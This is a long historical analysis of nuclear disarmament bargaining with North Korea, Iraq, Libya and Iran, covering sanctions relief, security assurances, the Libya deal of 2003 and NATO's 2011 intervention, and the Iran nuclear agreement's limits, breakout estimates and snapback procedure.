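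North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterward that security mattered more to his country than sanctions relief. He said it had asked for relief because it thought the United States would find military measures harder to take at that stage. If he was being candid, North Korea asked for sanctions relief instead of security assurances because it did not expect an assurance it could believe. North Korea remains nuclear-armed in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads in January 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more.

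## Iraq and Libya, 1991–2011: disarmament and the fear of regime change

The United States and its partners told Iraq and Libya to give up their long-range missiles and their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Both countries were under sanctions and had reason to fear an American attack. Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 but hid the evidence, and it was still under sanctions when American forces invaded in 2003. Libya disarmed openly the following winter, after American and British officials had told its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that they were not trying to remove him. Libya then received sanctions relief. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi.

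### What the Security Council offered Iraq

Israel had already tried to stop Iraq's nuclear program by force alone in June 1981, when its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor complex without a public threat beforehand. Pauly (2025) recounts in *The Art of Coercion* that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, responded by putting more resources into the program and hiding it. The United States learned how far the program had advanced only after the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

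The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the cease-fire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare these weapons and materials. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the sites, and the IAEA would handle nuclear disarmament.

The Council also kept the embargo it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait, with a different condition for ending each part.

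| Restriction | Paragraph | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil | 22 | The Council approves a plan for war compensation and agrees that Iraq has completed its disarmament |
| Ban on selling goods to Iraq, with exceptions for food and medicine | 21 | The Council reviews it every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" |
| Ban on selling arms to Iraq | 24 | The Council makes a further decision |

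Paragraph 22 promised Iraq a reward for disarming. Once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, the export ban would "have no further force or effect," whatever the members thought of Saddam's government. Iraq needed oil sales to pay for imports, which before the war had supplied about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

But the Council had to agree, so the United States or Britain could block relief with a veto. The paragraph also offered no relief for partial disarmament. France and Russia later wanted to lift sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Although the Council affirmed Iraq's sovereignty, it gave no assurance that Saddam could stay in power.

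### Disarming in secret

Saddam first told his scientists to resume enriching uranium, but he soon ordered his officials to destroy the banned weapons and cover up the programs. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons work, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about activities outsiders already knew about. Iraqi leaders expected brief inspections, and they feared that fuller admissions would give the United States a pretext to attack and make it harder for friendlier governments to defend Iraq.

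Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, along with many of the records, so it could not prove that it had disarmed. Inspectors also kept finding evidence of the old programs. In September 1991, Iraqis tried to stop an inspection team from leaving a parking lot with documents about nuclear weapons work. Iraq tended to admit only what inspectors had already proved, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat."

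In August 1991, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return, according to recordings of his meetings that became available after the 2003 invasion. The complaint came early, since the resolution was four months old and his government was still hiding a biological weapons program. But he made it in private, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be.

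Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, after refusing it for two years. According to a 2004 CIA review, Baghdad hoped this would end sanctions immediately. It did not, and in October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait, planning to pull them back in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States held the sanctions coalition together, and he backed down.

In August 1995, Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they packed documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Iraq also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into weapons and had rushed to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. The CIA review concluded that major concealment ended in 1995. But at the time, the admissions convinced many Western officials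 that Iraq was a skilled deceiver with more to hide.

### How the reward disappeared

In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and she called for a "successor regime." Paragraph 21 of Security Council Resolution 687 partly supported her position, because it made the ban on sales to Iraq depend on the government's general conduct, but paragraph 22 did not, because it made the ban on Iraqi exports depend on disarmament and the compensation plan.

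American politics would have made the original promise hard to keep anyway. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first director, later said that his strategy could work only if disarmament brought sanctions relief, but that lifting sanctions was "politically untenable for the American leadership." Saddam's advisers had reached a similar conclusion by early 1996. One of his vice presidents told him that relief now depended on American politics rather than on technical or legal questions.

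Saddam described his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." He expected the same punishment whether or not he complied, so p and q in the earlier model were equal. At a meeting in 1998, he complained that Iraq had carried out 95 percent of the UN's demands in three years and might spend ten more on the rest. He told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw." On August 5, Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with inspectors.

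That October, Congress passed and President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal. The act came too late to explain Iraq's decision in August, but it made a return to the old bargain less likely. A president who lifted sanctions would now be helping to finance a government that the United States officially sought to remove. Iraq promised to cooperate again in November, when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but the promise did not last. The inspectors left in mid-December, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days.

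### How much Saddam's concealment mattered

Other scholars place more of the blame on Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a "cheater's dilemma," in which Iraqi officials who had helped hide the programs feared that disclosing them would anger Saddam, even when he had authorized the disclosure. On this view, the government struggled to disclose them fully even after Saddam wanted it to. Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to think he still had the weapons, but Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records.

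Iraq's concealment is a good explanation for why sanctions were not eased before August 1995. Iraq was still hiding its biological weapons work and had not met the condition in paragraph 22, so the United States had a reason to keep the sanctions even without an ulterior motive. Concealment explains less about the following years, when Iraq had little left to reveal. But inspectors could not know that, and because records were missing, Iraq's truthful claims looked like its earlier false ones.

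Nobody can know whether Iraq would have regained its oil exports if it had told the truth in 1991. France and Russia would probably have pressed for it, and the United States would have found it harder to refuse. Saddam's deception therefore lost him his best chance of sanctions relief, and later American statements gave him little reason to keep seeking it.

By 2002, President George W. Bush was threatening to invade. Saddam let inspectors back in that November, although he had less reason than ever to believe that compliance would save him. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain this. Saddam may have thought that even a small chance of avoiding an attack was worth taking when the attack looked nearly certain. Bush finally demanded that Saddam leave the country within 48 hours, but he had said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. The invasion began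 in March 2003, and Iraq turned out to have no remaining weapons program.

### Libya's first bargain

Qaddafi had sought a nuclear weapon since 1970. He also supported terrorist groups, and in 1986 American aircraft bombed targets in Libya, including one of his homes. Two years later, Libyan agents bombed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States already had sanctions on Libya, and in 1992 the Security Council imposed its own to make Libya hand over two suspects.

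Scholars disagree about when Washington stopped trying to overthrow Qaddafi. Jentleson and Whytock (2005), in *Who “Won” Libya?*, say that the United States had shifted its aim to "policy change" by 1991, when the first President Bush suspended a covert operation against him. Pauly puts the change in 1998. Libya would have had trouble seeing any difference before 1998. In early 1992 it approached two former American officials and appeared flexible on Lockerbie and its weapons, but Washington showed little interest.

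In August 1998, the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie dispute from the dispute over Libya's weapons. If Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands, the UN Security Council would suspend its sanctions, but American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Qaddafi worried that prosecutors would use the trial against his government, so UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on an assurance that nobody would use the suspects to "undermine the Libyan regime." The suspects arrived on April 5, 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya had made one limited concession, received what it was promised and kept its government, while Iraq had no comparable experience with the United States.

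Secret talks with the United States and Britain began the next month. According to Martin Indyk, who led the American side, Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs, but Washington wanted to settle Lockerbie first. Meanwhile, Libya kept buying nuclear equipment. Around the end of 2001, it paid between $100 million and $200 million for an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who ran a black market in weapons technology. Pauly sees the purchase as insurance in case the talks failed. Qaddafi may also have hoped to get both the bomb and sanctions relief.

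### The secret talks of 2003

Britain did much to turn the talks toward weapons. A British minister raised the subject with Qaddafi in August 2002. The next month, Prime Minister Tony Blair and President Bush agreed that a weapons deal would bring normal relations, and Blair wrote to tell Qaddafi. In March 2003, Qaddafi's son Seif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air." According to William Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), a British officer brought the message to the CIA just as the invasion of Iraq began. Tobey had served on Bush's National Security Council staff and based his account partly on interviews with the negotiators.

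The Americans and British demanded that Libya admit to its programs, open them to American and British inspectors, and permanently eliminate them. The Libyans wanted a sign of good faith first and asked for nonaggression pacts and other security guarantees. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer leading the American side, refused to offer anything until inspectors had confirmed that Libya was disarming.

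Libya therefore received a series of personal assurances instead of a treaty. William Burns, the American negotiator in 2001, had already told the Libyans that Washington had "no interest in regime change." Bush sent word that Libya could rejoin "the family of nations" if it disarmed, and in November he wrote directly to Qaddafi.

On October 3, 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The CIA's director stopped him, and a British intelligence officer told the Libyans privately instead. Seif later said that this discretion had reassured his father, who had feared that the Americans were looking for a pretext to attack.

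The main steps followed in this order.

| Date | Libya | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| April–September 2003 | Discusses disarming but resists inspections | Insist on verification before any reward |
| October 7 | Hears that its shipment has been seized | Present evidence of its enrichment program |
| October 19–29 | Admits foreign experts but gives incomplete answers | Inspect weapons sites |
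| November 20 | Agrees to a second visit | Present a secret recording of Khan and Libya's nuclear chief |
| December 1–12 | Reveals its nuclear weapons program, warhead designs and 25 tons of mustard agent | Inspect again |
| December 18–19 | Announces that it will disarm | Blair promises a positive response, and he and Bush welcome the decision |
| January 2004 | Joins the Chemical Weapons Convention and starts giving up its most sensitive equipment | Catalogue and remove the equipment |
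| February 2004 | Continues dismantling | The United States ends its ban on travel to Libya |
| April 23, 2004 | Continues dismantling | The United States eases trade sanctions |
| September 2004 | Has given up everything it bought from Khan | The United States lifts most remaining sanctions |
| May–June 2006 | Has completed most of its part | The United States restores full relations and takes Libya off its terrorism list |

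Libya gave up its leverage early. On January 25, 2004, only five weeks after the announcement, an American C-17 transport plane landed near Tripoli, according to Tobey's *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (2014). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya* describes the April measures as a reward for progress in dismantling. The United States did not restore full diplomatic relations until May 31, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2010). North Korea had kept its plutonium facilities under the Agreed Framework while it waited for its reactors, whereas Libya had to trust that the United States would reciprocate after the equipment was gone.

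The United States rewarded Libya for disarming, partly because Bush and Blair wanted other governments to follow its example. An American official told a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2005 that Libya's choice had been "amply rewarded," according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*.

### Why Qaddafi agreed

Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya had made its announcement days after American soldiers captured Saddam. But the Libyans had revealed the most secret parts of their program before the capture, and news of it made Qaddafi hesitate. Blair had to spend half an hour on the phone persuading him to go ahead.

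The invasion probably made Qaddafi take the talks more seriously, though it also gave him a reason to pull out. He could see that the United States would overthrow a government over these weapons, and he worried that admitting to his own would give it an excuse to overthrow him. His son Seif said Qaddafi "suspected an ambush." Libya had offered to give up its programs in 1999, when no invasion was in prospect, and it kept importing centrifuge parts for months after Baghdad fell.

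The *BBC China* seizure explains the timing better. Libya had refused real inspections for six months, then admitted foreign experts less than two weeks after hearing about the seizure. It could no longer deny having an enrichment program, so admitting to one would reveal less. But the seizure cannot explain why Libya had already approached Britain in March, before the ship was stopped.

Jentleson and Whytock give the most weight to years of negotiation. They think force mattered, but probably less than a steady exchange of concessions for sanctions relief, combined with repeated promises that the goal was to change Libya's policy, not its government. Sanctions kept out the American equipment that Libya's oil industry depended on, and engineers were searching junkyards for spare parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* also lists the prospect of foreign investment among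 the likely reasons for the decision.

Their account is better at explaining why Qaddafi thought a deal might be worth making than why he bought a centrifuge plant during the negotiations or confessed when he did. The evidence fits a leader who wanted relief, doubted he would be safe, and kept his centrifuge program as insurance until his opponents showed him that they knew about it.

Libya is still an imperfect comparison with Iraq. Libya's nuclear program was far from producing a weapon, and much of its equipment was outdated or unassembled, so Qaddafi had less to give up than a government close to a bomb. Saddam had also invaded a neighbor, which made any American promise to leave him in power harder to believe.

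### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011, Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces moved to crush the revolt. On March 17, the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American and allied strikes began two days later, and NATO then led a campaign that lasted seven months. Rebels captured and killed Qaddafi on October 20.

Britain had made the most explicit promise. In a joint letter of June 2006, Britain and Libya each pledged not to use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence" and to settle disputes peacefully. Pauly thinks Britain broke this commitment. Britain could reply that the phrase comes from the UN Charter, which also lets the Security Council authorize force. The United States had given no written security assurance, but Pauly argues that it broke the one implied in the 2003 bargain.

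The argument for treating the 2011 intervention as separate from Libya's disarmament is that Qaddafi had been promised better relations for giving up his weapons, but nobody had promised to ignore how he treated a rebellion. *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011* (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015) describes the intervention as a response to his violence against the population. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a policy brief based on a 2013 journal article, disputes this, arguing that Qaddafi did not target civilians and that NATO mainly sought to overthrow him. The length of the bombing makes it plausible that the campaign began as an effort to protect civilians and became one to overthrow him.

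American officials do not seem to have decided to break a promise. Pauly compared memoirs of the White House debates and found that senior advisers did not bring up the 2003 bargain. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that Iran might conclude it needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Burns, who was involved in both the bargain and the debates, later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

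On balance, the intervention was a response to a new crisis, though overthrowing Qaddafi went well beyond protecting civilians. A government deciding whether to disarm has little reason to care what would prompt a later attack, so q is the chance of an attack for any reason. A promise limited to the weapons dispute does not cover an attack prompted by a civil war, a massacre, a terrorist attack or a new American president. A nuclear weapon might deter intervention in any of those cases. This worry is greatest for a ruler who expects to use violence against his own people, since he is the most likely to give other states a new reason to intervene.

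Keeping the program would not necessarily have saved Qaddafi. American intelligence had estimated that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but analysts later decided that they had overestimated the country's abilities. Qaddafi might have faced the same rebellion in 2011 with no bomb and with sanctions still in place.

### The quarrel over a "Libya model"

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea and Iran cited Libya as a warning against disarmament. A North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country." Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Qaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and added, "Look where we are, and in what position they are now."

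The argument came up again in April 2018, as Trump prepared for his first summit with Kim Jong Un. Bolton, now the national security adviser, said the administration had the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 in mind. He meant that North Korea should ship out its weapons program quickly and receive its rewards afterward. In May, the North Korean diplomat Kim Kye Gwan accused Washington of trying to impose "the destiny of Libya or Iraq" on his country.

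Trump then said that he was not following the Libyan model, but he took the term to mean the 2011 war. He said that the United States had "decimated" Libya and that the same would most likely happen to North Korea if it did not make a deal. He meant to reassure Kim but ended up threatening him. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the comparison, and a North Korean official called him a "political dummy." Trump canceled the summit the same day, but then reversed himself and met Kim in Singapore in June.

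North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan war, so Qaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them. But his fall gave North Korean officials an argument for keeping their weapons that American negotiators found hard to answer. Iran, by contrast, had no bomb. Khamenei still accepted a nuclear agreement in 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death. Unlike Libya, however, Iran was allowed to keep its enrichment plants.

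## Iran, 2013–2016: sanctions relief for limits on enrichment

Iran kept its enrichment plants because the United States dropped its longstanding demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. The UN Security Council had required this since 2006. In 2013, American negotiators signaled that they could accept a small enrichment program under close inspection. Iran agreed to a temporary freeze that November and, in July 2015, to a much longer agreement that limited its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The 2015 agreement covers details as small as centrifuge pipework and carpet imports, but it contains no specific promise not to attack Iran.

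### Sanctions, threats and a channel through Oman

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed in early 2006 after complaining that the Europeans had demanded much and offered little. The Security Council imposed sanctions that December. In September 2009, President Obama revealed a second enrichment plant, which Iran had been building secretly inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

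Israel threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear program, and the United States kept the option open. Obama paired the threat with an offer from the start. In an interview published by the Washington think tank FDD (2025), the journalist Jay Solomon recalled that Obama wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, soon after taking office. In the letter, Solomon said, Obama wrote that he wanted negotiations and no conflict, but that a conflict was possible if they reached no agreement.

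Sanctions did the immediate damage. The United States relied on secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms and banks for doing business with a sanctioned state. A bank in Seoul or Frankfurt that handled payments for Iranian oil risked losing access to the American financial system. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. By early 2013, Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by half, according to *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016). Burns, who had earlier negotiated with Libya, led the secret talks with Iran.

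Burns also thought that American willingness to talk had made the sanctions more effective, because it helped win other governments' support. The sanctions depended on countries that might not have joined if the United States had refused to negotiate.

According to ThePrint, Sultan Qaboos of Oman returned from a visit to Tehran believing that Khamenei was open to secret talks. Qaboos hosted American and Iranian officials in Muscat in July 2012, but they could not agree about enrichment. The Iranians claimed a right to it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Americans replied that Iran could import its fuel. In The World's *In nuclear negotiations, diplomacy can be a slog* (2019), Jake Sullivan, an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, recalled that he had to tell her the result in coded language in Mongolia.

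Burns and Sullivan flew to Muscat on a military plane in March 2013, when Iran's formal talks with six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) were making little progress. American officials said in MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013) that the Iranians had avoided private meetings at those talks for fear that the news would get out.

The American position on enrichment was also changing. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, told Al-Monitor (2014) that the channel began after Obama sent word that he could accept a limited enrichment program as part of an otherwise acceptable deal. He said this was not a specific trade. Pauly dates the American offer to August 2013, so Washington may have hinted at the concession first and committed to it later. Burns (2015) defended it by arguing that Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and that the United States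 could not "wish or bomb away" that knowledge.

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to engage with the West and improve the economy. According to Ali Akbar Salehi, then foreign minister, Rouhani learned of the secret channel only after his victory (Al-Monitor, 2015). Burns found the Iranians he met before the election cautious and authorized only to explore. Rouhani's negotiators were tough, but they could make a deal.

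### A six-month test

Iran and the six powers reached a renewable six-month interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, in Geneva on November 24, 2013. Most of the terms in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* are steps that either side could undo.

| Who acted | Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Stop enriching above 5 percent | Resume |
| Iran | Leave idle centrifuges idle and install no more | Switch them on |
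| Iran | Dilute half of its 20 percent uranium and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel | Enrich or convert it again, which takes time |
| Iran | Halt the main work on the Arak reactor | Resume |
| The powers | Let Iran bring home an agreed amount of oil revenue | Stop further transfers |
| The powers | Suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars | Reimpose them |
| The powers | Pause efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further | Resume |

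Iran also gave inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow. The relief was worth about $7 billion, and the main sanctions on Iranian oil and banking stayed in force.

Burns believed the two sides distrusted each other too much to go straight to a full agreement. The interim deal let each government see whether the other would keep small commitments before relying on it to keep larger ones. North Korea had waited years to find out whether it would get its reactors, while Iran could check within months whether its money had arrived. Iran complied and the sanctions held, contrary to critics' predictions, and the parties extended the deal while they negotiated its successor. Because so little was at stake, this compliance could not show how either government would act once the main sanctions were gone, or after an American election.

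In the interim deal, the parties also agreed that the final one would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme" and that, after its term ended, Iran would have the same status as any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the interim deal protected Iran's right to enrich, while Secretary of State John Kerry said no inherent right existed. Both could accept the wording because it described what Iran would do and left the question of rights open.

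### The limits and their end dates

The World reported that Wendy Sherman, who led the American team in the formal talks, compared the negotiation to a Rubik's cube because the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment, the choice of sites and the inspections all affected one another. The negotiators finished the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on July 14, 2015. The full text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which the Council adopted six days later.

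Most of the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, January 16, 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts. The end dates below are counted from that day.

| Limit | Duration | End date |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, all of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Only small-scale testing of advanced centrifuges | 10 years, looser after 8½ | January 2026 |
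| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, or its equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No additional heavy-water reactors and no reprocessing | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Daily inspector access to Natanz, and a deadline for access to suspect sites | 15 years | January 2031 |
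| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Export of all spent fuel from Arak | Life of the reactor | None |
| No nuclear weapons | Permanent | None |

At Fordow, the plant hardest to bomb, Iran had 16 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. It agreed to remove ten and keep the other six, which held 1,044 centrifuges, free of uranium. Russia would help convert two of the six to make stable isotopes, and the site would become a physics and technology center.

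The unfinished reactor at Arak could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iran agreed to remove the reactor vessel, fill its openings with concrete and build a new core with foreign help. According to the design attached to the deal, the new core would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239 after a fuel cycle of about 250 days, and the plutonium would be less pure than weapons-grade. A simple bomb needs about 6 kilograms.

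Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection rights, and promised to seek its ratification by October 2023. If inspectors suspected secret work at an undeclared site, they had 14 days to settle the matter with Iran. A Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Decisions required five of the eight votes, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that the total of 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a small site.

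### From a few months to about a year

Breakout time is the estimated time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, it depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the centrifuges can do it. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. A rough calculation goes as follows:

1. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of work.
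2. Most of this work comes early. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, the centrifuges have to remove about 810 of the other atoms, but getting from there to 90 percent means removing only about 180 more. With plenty of 3.67 percent uranium, a state needs only about 1,200 more units.
3. The 300 kilograms that Iran could keep was too little for a bomb. It represented about 900 units of completed work, which left about 4,100 to do.
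4. An IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550.

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and roughly 10,000 running. Sullivan said in a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Under the Obama Administration Iranian Nuclear Stockpile Was Reduced by 97%* that Iran's nuclear stockpile shrank by 97 percent. If 300 kilograms remained, Iran had started with about 10,000 kilograms. The table shows the effect of each cut separately and of both together.

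| Running centrifuges | Stockpile | Work still needed | Work done per year | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 kg | 1,200 | 9,000 | 1.6 months |
| 5,060 | 10,000 kg | 1,200 | 4,550 | 3.2 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg | 4,100 | 9,000 | 5.5 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,100 | 4,550 | 10.8 months |

Iran would also have needed time to rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment. Adding that time brings the first and last rows close to the Obama administration's estimates of two to three months before the deal and about a year under it. Neither cut alone would have extended the time to about a year.

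Iran could have shortened the one-year breakout time by reinstalling centrifuges from storage, but inspectors would have noticed. The estimate leaves out any secret plant, which is why the powers wanted to monitor uranium ore and centrifuge parts for so long. It covers only the time to produce the material, and turning that into a working weapon would take longer.

### Which sanctions ended

Iran had to make its cuts before receiving the main relief, but the UN, the EU and the United States were to grant that relief on the same day the IAEA confirmed the cuts. Each gave a different kind of relief.

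| Authority | Ended | Suspended or waived | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Seven earlier resolutions, subject to snapback | None | Restrictions on arms sales for 5 years, missile technology for 8 and nuclear purchases for 10 |
| EU | Regulations against Iranian oil, banking, insurance and shipping | The policy decisions behind those regulations, until October 2023 | Arms and missile restrictions and some asset freezes, until October 2023 |
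| US | Four executive orders, part of a fifth, and the blacklisting of many banks and companies | Laws that punish foreign firms for dealing with Iran's oil, banking and shipping sectors | Most of the ban on American trade with Iran, and sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles |

The waivers were the weakest part of the relief. A waiver is a president's decision not to apply a law, which stays on the books. The president has to keep renewing the waiver, and a successor can stop. The United States promised to ask Congress to end the laws only after eight years, in October 2023, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Obama would leave office in January 2017, and the waivers would then depend on his successor.

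US sanctions relief applied mainly to foreigners. American companies still could not trade with Iran, except for activities such as selling passenger aircraft and importing carpets and food. Their foreign subsidiaries could get licenses to do business there. But European companies trading with Iran had to keep their payments out of the US financial system, because American banks remained off limits.

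The powers also offered civil nuclear cooperation, though permission to keep enriching mattered more to Iran. An annex lists modern power reactors, fuel, nuclear medicine, a safety center, fusion research and desalination. Most of these offers are loosely worded ("as appropriate," "are prepared to cooperate") and, unlike the 1994 deal with North Korea, specify no megawatts or delivery dates. The promises about the Arak reactor and fuel for a research reactor in Tehran were firmer. If Iran could find no seller for the Tehran fuel, the powers would supply uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, about 5 kilograms at a time, and send each new batch only after inspectors confirmed that Iran had used the last one.

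### How snapback worked

Snapback was the procedure by which earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A government that accused Iran of breaking the deal would take these steps:

1. It brought the complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both could then consider it for another 15 days.
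3. If the board gave an opinion, which was not binding, the Joint Commission had up to five days to discuss it.
4. A government that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance."
5. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.
6. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

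The Council needs nine of its 15 votes to pass a resolution, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia or China could therefore have blocked an ordinary proposal for new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council voted instead on whether to continue the relief, so a Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped bring the sanctions back. The United States, Britain and France could each restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the resolution. The three European governments used the procedure in 2025.

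This design made relief easier to offer, since Western governments could withdraw it without Russian or Chinese consent. Iran had no equivalent protection. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and then to the Council, but a failed vote there would only restore the sanctions on Iran. Iran could instead stop complying, and it warned in the text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect.

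### What the United States did not promise

Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority. A law passed in May 2015 gave Congress 60 days to review it, as the Institute for Palestine Studies notes. Senate Democrats blocked a vote to disapprove the deal that September, so it survived without Congress voting in its favor. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States called it a "non-binding political arrangement."

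Under the deal, the "U.S. Administration," acting "consistent with the respective roles of the President and ..." would refrain from reimposing the sanctions. This wording left Congress free to pass new sanctions and made it easy for a future president who disliked the deal to leave it.

No government gave Iran a negative security assurance. All the parties to the deal reaffirmed the principles of the UN Charter, which restricts the use of force, but they had already accepted those principles when they joined the UN. North Korea, by contrast, had received a nuclear assurance in 1994 and a broader statement in 2005. Israel, which was threatening most openly to bomb Iran, was not a party to the deal and had made no promises.

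Iran's protection came mostly from its ability to punish a broken promise by restarting its nuclear program. It put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage at Natanz instead of destroying them, and its engineers still knew how to build more. Libya, by contrast, had let the United States fly its equipment out of the country. According to Sullivan, in an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Iran wanted to keep some civilian nuclear capacity, and cynics would add that it also wanted the option of a bomb later.

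The Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick led secret ‘back channel’ negotiations for Iran deal* quotes Burns's memoir, in which he recalled that sanctions relief was at the front of the Iranians' minds. This suggests that Iran treated the offer mainly as compensation for limiting its program, but it does not show that Iran felt safe. Khamenei had pointed to Qaddafi's fate in 2011, and he may have put little trust in an American promise not to attack.

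### Pressure or the concession on enrichment

Those who credit pressure for the agreement point to its timing. Iran began bargaining seriously after losing half its oil exports, and Rouhani won election partly by promising to repair the economy. Burns thought the leverage from sanctions made direct talks worth trying in early 2013.

Those who credit the American concession can point to the failed meeting of July 2012, when the Iranians would not give up enrichment even though sanctions were already severe. The European talks of 2003 to 2005 had also collapsed after Iran refused to extend a temporary suspension of enrichment. Between 2006 and 2013, while sanctions tightened, Iran increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000.

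By November 2013, sanctions had hurt Iran for another year, Washington had signaled that it would accept some enrichment, and Rouhani had become president. Nobody can fully separate the effects of these changes. The two sides had met twice through the secret channel before Rouhani's election, so his election cannot explain why the channel opened, but it probably helps explain why the talks then moved quickly.

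The failed meeting is good evidence that Iran would not have agreed without the concession on enrichment. But the concession was probably not enough by itself. A government with healthy oil sales would have had little reason to put two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. Most likely, sanctions made Iran want a deal and the concession made the terms acceptable.

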